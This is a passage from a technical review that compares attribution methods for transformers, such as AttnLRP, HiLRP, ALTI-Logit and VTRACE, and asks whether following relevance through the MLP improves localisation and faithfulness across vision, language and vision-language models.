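On the large Vision Transformer, the corrections raised FullGrad+'s removal score from 45.1 to 62.4, whereas combining it with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, lowered the score to 42.1. Mehri and colleagues trace the problem to normalisation. As an input grows from zero in a straight line, a normalisation layer's output reaches its final value almost at once and then stays there. An average over a fixed number of steps misses this change because nearly all of it happens close to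 zero.

### What the component ablation tests

The LibraGrad ablation on EVA2-S described in the previous section also tests the activation rule. Restoring the ordinary gradient at the activation lowered FullGrad+'s removal score only from 71.7 to 71.6 and its precision on outlines from 79.4 to 79.3. Mehri and colleagues attribute these small drops to saturation, since hidden units often operate far from zero, where the rule's slope nearly equals the ordinary gradient.

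The MLP can still be important, because credit passes through it under either rule. The correction for the gated MLP's product made a much larger difference. Without it, everything that reaches the output through an MLP gets too much weight. Getting the MLP's total right therefore seems more important than getting the exact slope right at each activation, at least in this one model.

The ablation doesn't include a direct test, which would block the gradient through every MLP while leaving the residual connections open. This test would need only a small change to the code.

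### Finding the subject of a verb

In subject-verb agreement, the relevant evidence is known in advance. The verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is plural because its subject is "keys". Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 natural sentences of this kind and identified each verb's subject with an automatic grammar parser. They explained the logit of the verb form the model chose minus the logit of the other form, and scored the explanations only for correct predictions.

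An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to a later subject. Correcting these annotations raises ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. This score is 1 if the method always ranks the correct subject first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

The earlier top-two results gave ALTI-Logit the lead on GPT-2 and AttnLRP the lead on Llama. The table gives relevance mass, which is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject:

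| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP with fixed attention weights | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.208 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.342 | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.255 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.402 | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.198 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.288 | 0.221 | 0.387 | 0.151 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
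| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.266 | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.192 | 0.127 |

The comparison between ALTI-Logit and LRP with fixed attention weights comes closest to isolating the effect of the MLP. Both methods hold attention weights and normalisation constant, but only LRP propagates relevance through the MLP. If this helped to find the subject, LRP should consistently do better.

Whether ALTI-Logit or LRP better identifies the subject depends on the model and the measure. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit more often places the subject among the top two tokens, but LRP assigns it slightly more relevance. On the larger Llama model, LRP more often places the subject in the top two, but ALTI-Logit assigns it more relevance.

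The two methods also combine layers differently, which could account for some of this. In example heatmaps for the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both the subject and the start-of-text marker. If it does this regularly, the marker takes one of the top two places. The test measures only localisation, so it doesn't show which method better predicts the effect of removing words.

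The results of the simple gradient baselines vary just as much between models. The length of the gradient alone matches AttnLRP on BERT-base in the top-two test (both 78%), but on the smaller Llama model it reaches only 28%, close to the 24% for random scores. Gradient × Input does no better than chance on GPT-2 small. The propagation methods are clearly better than these baselines on GPT-2 and Llama, but they correct attention, normalisation and the MLP together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each correction.

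A different kind of localisation test measures agreement with human annotators, and scores on it can improve without any information from the MLP. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared the output of 13 methods with words that annotators had marked as reasons for a label. On film reviews, GAE tied for the best score among existing methods, with an F1 of 0.350. The paper's own network, a small one trained to predict such markings, scored 0.398, although its only input was attention weights from BERT's last layer and its training examples came from other tasks. It learned to predict which words people consider important, and these may not be the words the classifier used.

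### Newer vision architectures

The HiLRP paper compares HiLRP with 14 other methods on ten networks, two of them convolutional. Nishankar and colleagues used 100 ImageNet-S images for the full comparison and scored it with the Pointing Game. Only the two standard transformers allow a comparison between methods that follow the MLP and methods built from attention maps:

| Method | Base Vision Transformer | Base DeiT |
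|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Rollout performs about as well as choosing a point at random. AttnLRP performs better, but unlike rollout, it accounts for the class, the value vectors and normalisation. Attention combined with gradients performs about as well as AttnLRP. With 100 images, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04, so differences of 0.04 and 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

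HiLRP and AttnLRP both pass relevance through the MLP. They differ mainly in the attention rule and in HiLRP's additional rules for newer layers. HiLRP scores higher than AttnLRP on five of the eight transformers and lower on the other three.

HiLRP has the highest average across the transformers, but its scores are less consistent than the paper claims. Its lowest score in the paper's table is 0.70, on the base Vision Transformer, although the paper names MobileViT-v2, where HiLRP scores 0.86, as its weakest model. The paper also describes HiLRP's spread as the smallest, but LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered images, stays between 0.80 and 0.90 on all eight.

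Agreement with Shapley values is stronger evidence for the propagation rules than Pointing Game results are. HiLRP's rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.53 on Swin, 0.53 on PVT and 0.42 on EfficientViT, compared with 0.31, 0.28 and 0.32 for the best ordinary gradient method. Ordinary gradients also pass through the MLP, so HiLRP's advantage comes from better rules for the whole network rather than from including the MLP.

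The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 methods and eight networks. Most of its Pointing Game scores are identical to those in the HiLRP paper, even though it reports using 1,000 images, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. Its main new result is that a method's success on one architecture is a poor guide to its success on another. The average rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was only 0.17.

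The benchmark tested AttnLRP and rollout only on the base Vision Transformer. AttnLRP localised better (0.83 against 0.64), while rollout's maps changed much less when the image was altered slightly (0.09 against 0.93, where lower is better). Rollout's stability is weak evidence of quality, because its maps were also nearly flat. Neither method has a score against exact object outlines, and the benchmark's two faithfulness measures did not reliably distinguish the methods.

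### Vision-language models that reason in words

Some vision-language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so an image patch can influence the answer through words the model wrote earlier. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight attribution methods in this setting, including rollout, AttnLRP and the paper's own method, VTRACE.

They used Qwen3-VL-8B and six sets of visual questions. For each question, they kept the model's response fixed, removed or restored input tokens in order of importance, and measured how likely the model still found that response. One version of the test changed only image tokens, and the other changed both image and text tokens. The averages over the six sets are:

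| Method | Image, insertion (higher is better) | Image, deletion (lower is better) | Both, insertion | Both, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

AttnLRP beats rollout on deletion in all twelve combinations of question set and test version, and on insertion in nine. These results are more consistent than its results on image classifiers, but as before, the two methods differ in almost every way.

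VTRACE beats both in every combination without following the MLP. It gives each pair of tokens a weight $W_{ij}$ based on how strongly token i's transformed vector points in the direction of what the attention block adds to token j. It first subtracts the average vector of all image or all text tokens, so that only what distinguishes token i counts. After averaging the positive weights over layers and rescaling them, it adds up all direct and indirect routes:

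$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because tokens can influence only later tokens. Suppose a patch has weight 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on a word in the reasoning, and that word has weight 0.4 on the answer. With γ = 1, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Finally, VTRACE rescales the image scores according to how much the response depends on the image and on the text.

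The ablation suggests that most of VTRACE's advantage comes from the indirect routes. Without them, its image scores fell to 0.578 for insertion and 0.362 for deletion, roughly level with AttnLRP. When both kinds of token changed, it did worse than AttnLRP, at 0.470 and 0.273. The method is still an approximation because W averages over layers. The sum therefore includes routes that information cannot take through the network, such as one in which a token receives information in a late layer and passes it on in an earlier one.

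VTRACE got good results on a removal test even though it leaves out the MLP. Yuan and colleagues did not test a version that includes the MLP, so this result doesn't show that the MLP is irrelevant. For a sequence of 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed about 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP.

### What each comparison isolates

The table includes the DecompX ablation by Modarressi and colleagues from the earlier section on the MLP because it is the only comparison here that removes the MLP and changes nothing else.

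| Comparison | What differs | Effect on localisation | Effect on faithfulness | Isolates the MLP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenTM and GAE (Mehri and colleagues) | Token weights in attention, MLP matrices, starting lengths | TokenTM better on three of six models | TokenTM slightly worse on all four datasets with the base model, better on three of six other models | No |
| AttnLRP or DecompX and GAE (Mehri and colleagues) | Rules for the whole network, and whether scores accumulate over layers | Lower on average, with large differences between models | Lower on average, with large differences between models | No |
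| Slope and ordinary gradient at the activation (Mehri and colleagues) | Activation rule only | Slope better by 0.1 points | Slope better by 0.1 points | No, both include it |
| Gated MLP with and without correction (Mehri and colleagues) | Rule for the product only | Correction adds 8.3 points | Correction adds 4.7 points | No, both include it |
| LRP with fixed attention weights and ALTI-Logit (Arras and colleagues) | MLP, and how layers combine | Depends on model and measure | Not tested | Partly |
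| AttnLRP and rollout on the base Vision Transformer (Nishankar and colleagues) | Nearly everything | AttnLRP better | No reliable difference | No |
| HiLRP and AttnLRP (Nishankar and colleagues) | Attention rule, rules for newer layers | HiLRP better on five of eight models | No reliable comparison | No, both include it |
| AttnLRP and rollout on Qwen3-VL (Yuan and colleagues) | Nearly everything | Not tested | AttnLRP better on deletion, usually better on insertion | No |
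| VTRACE and AttnLRP on Qwen3-VL (Yuan and colleagues) | VTRACE omits the MLP but traces indirect routes | Not tested | VTRACE better throughout | No |
| DecompX with and without the MLP (Modarressi and colleagues) | MLP only | Not tested | Better with the MLP on three of four text datasets, nearly equal on the fourth | Yes |
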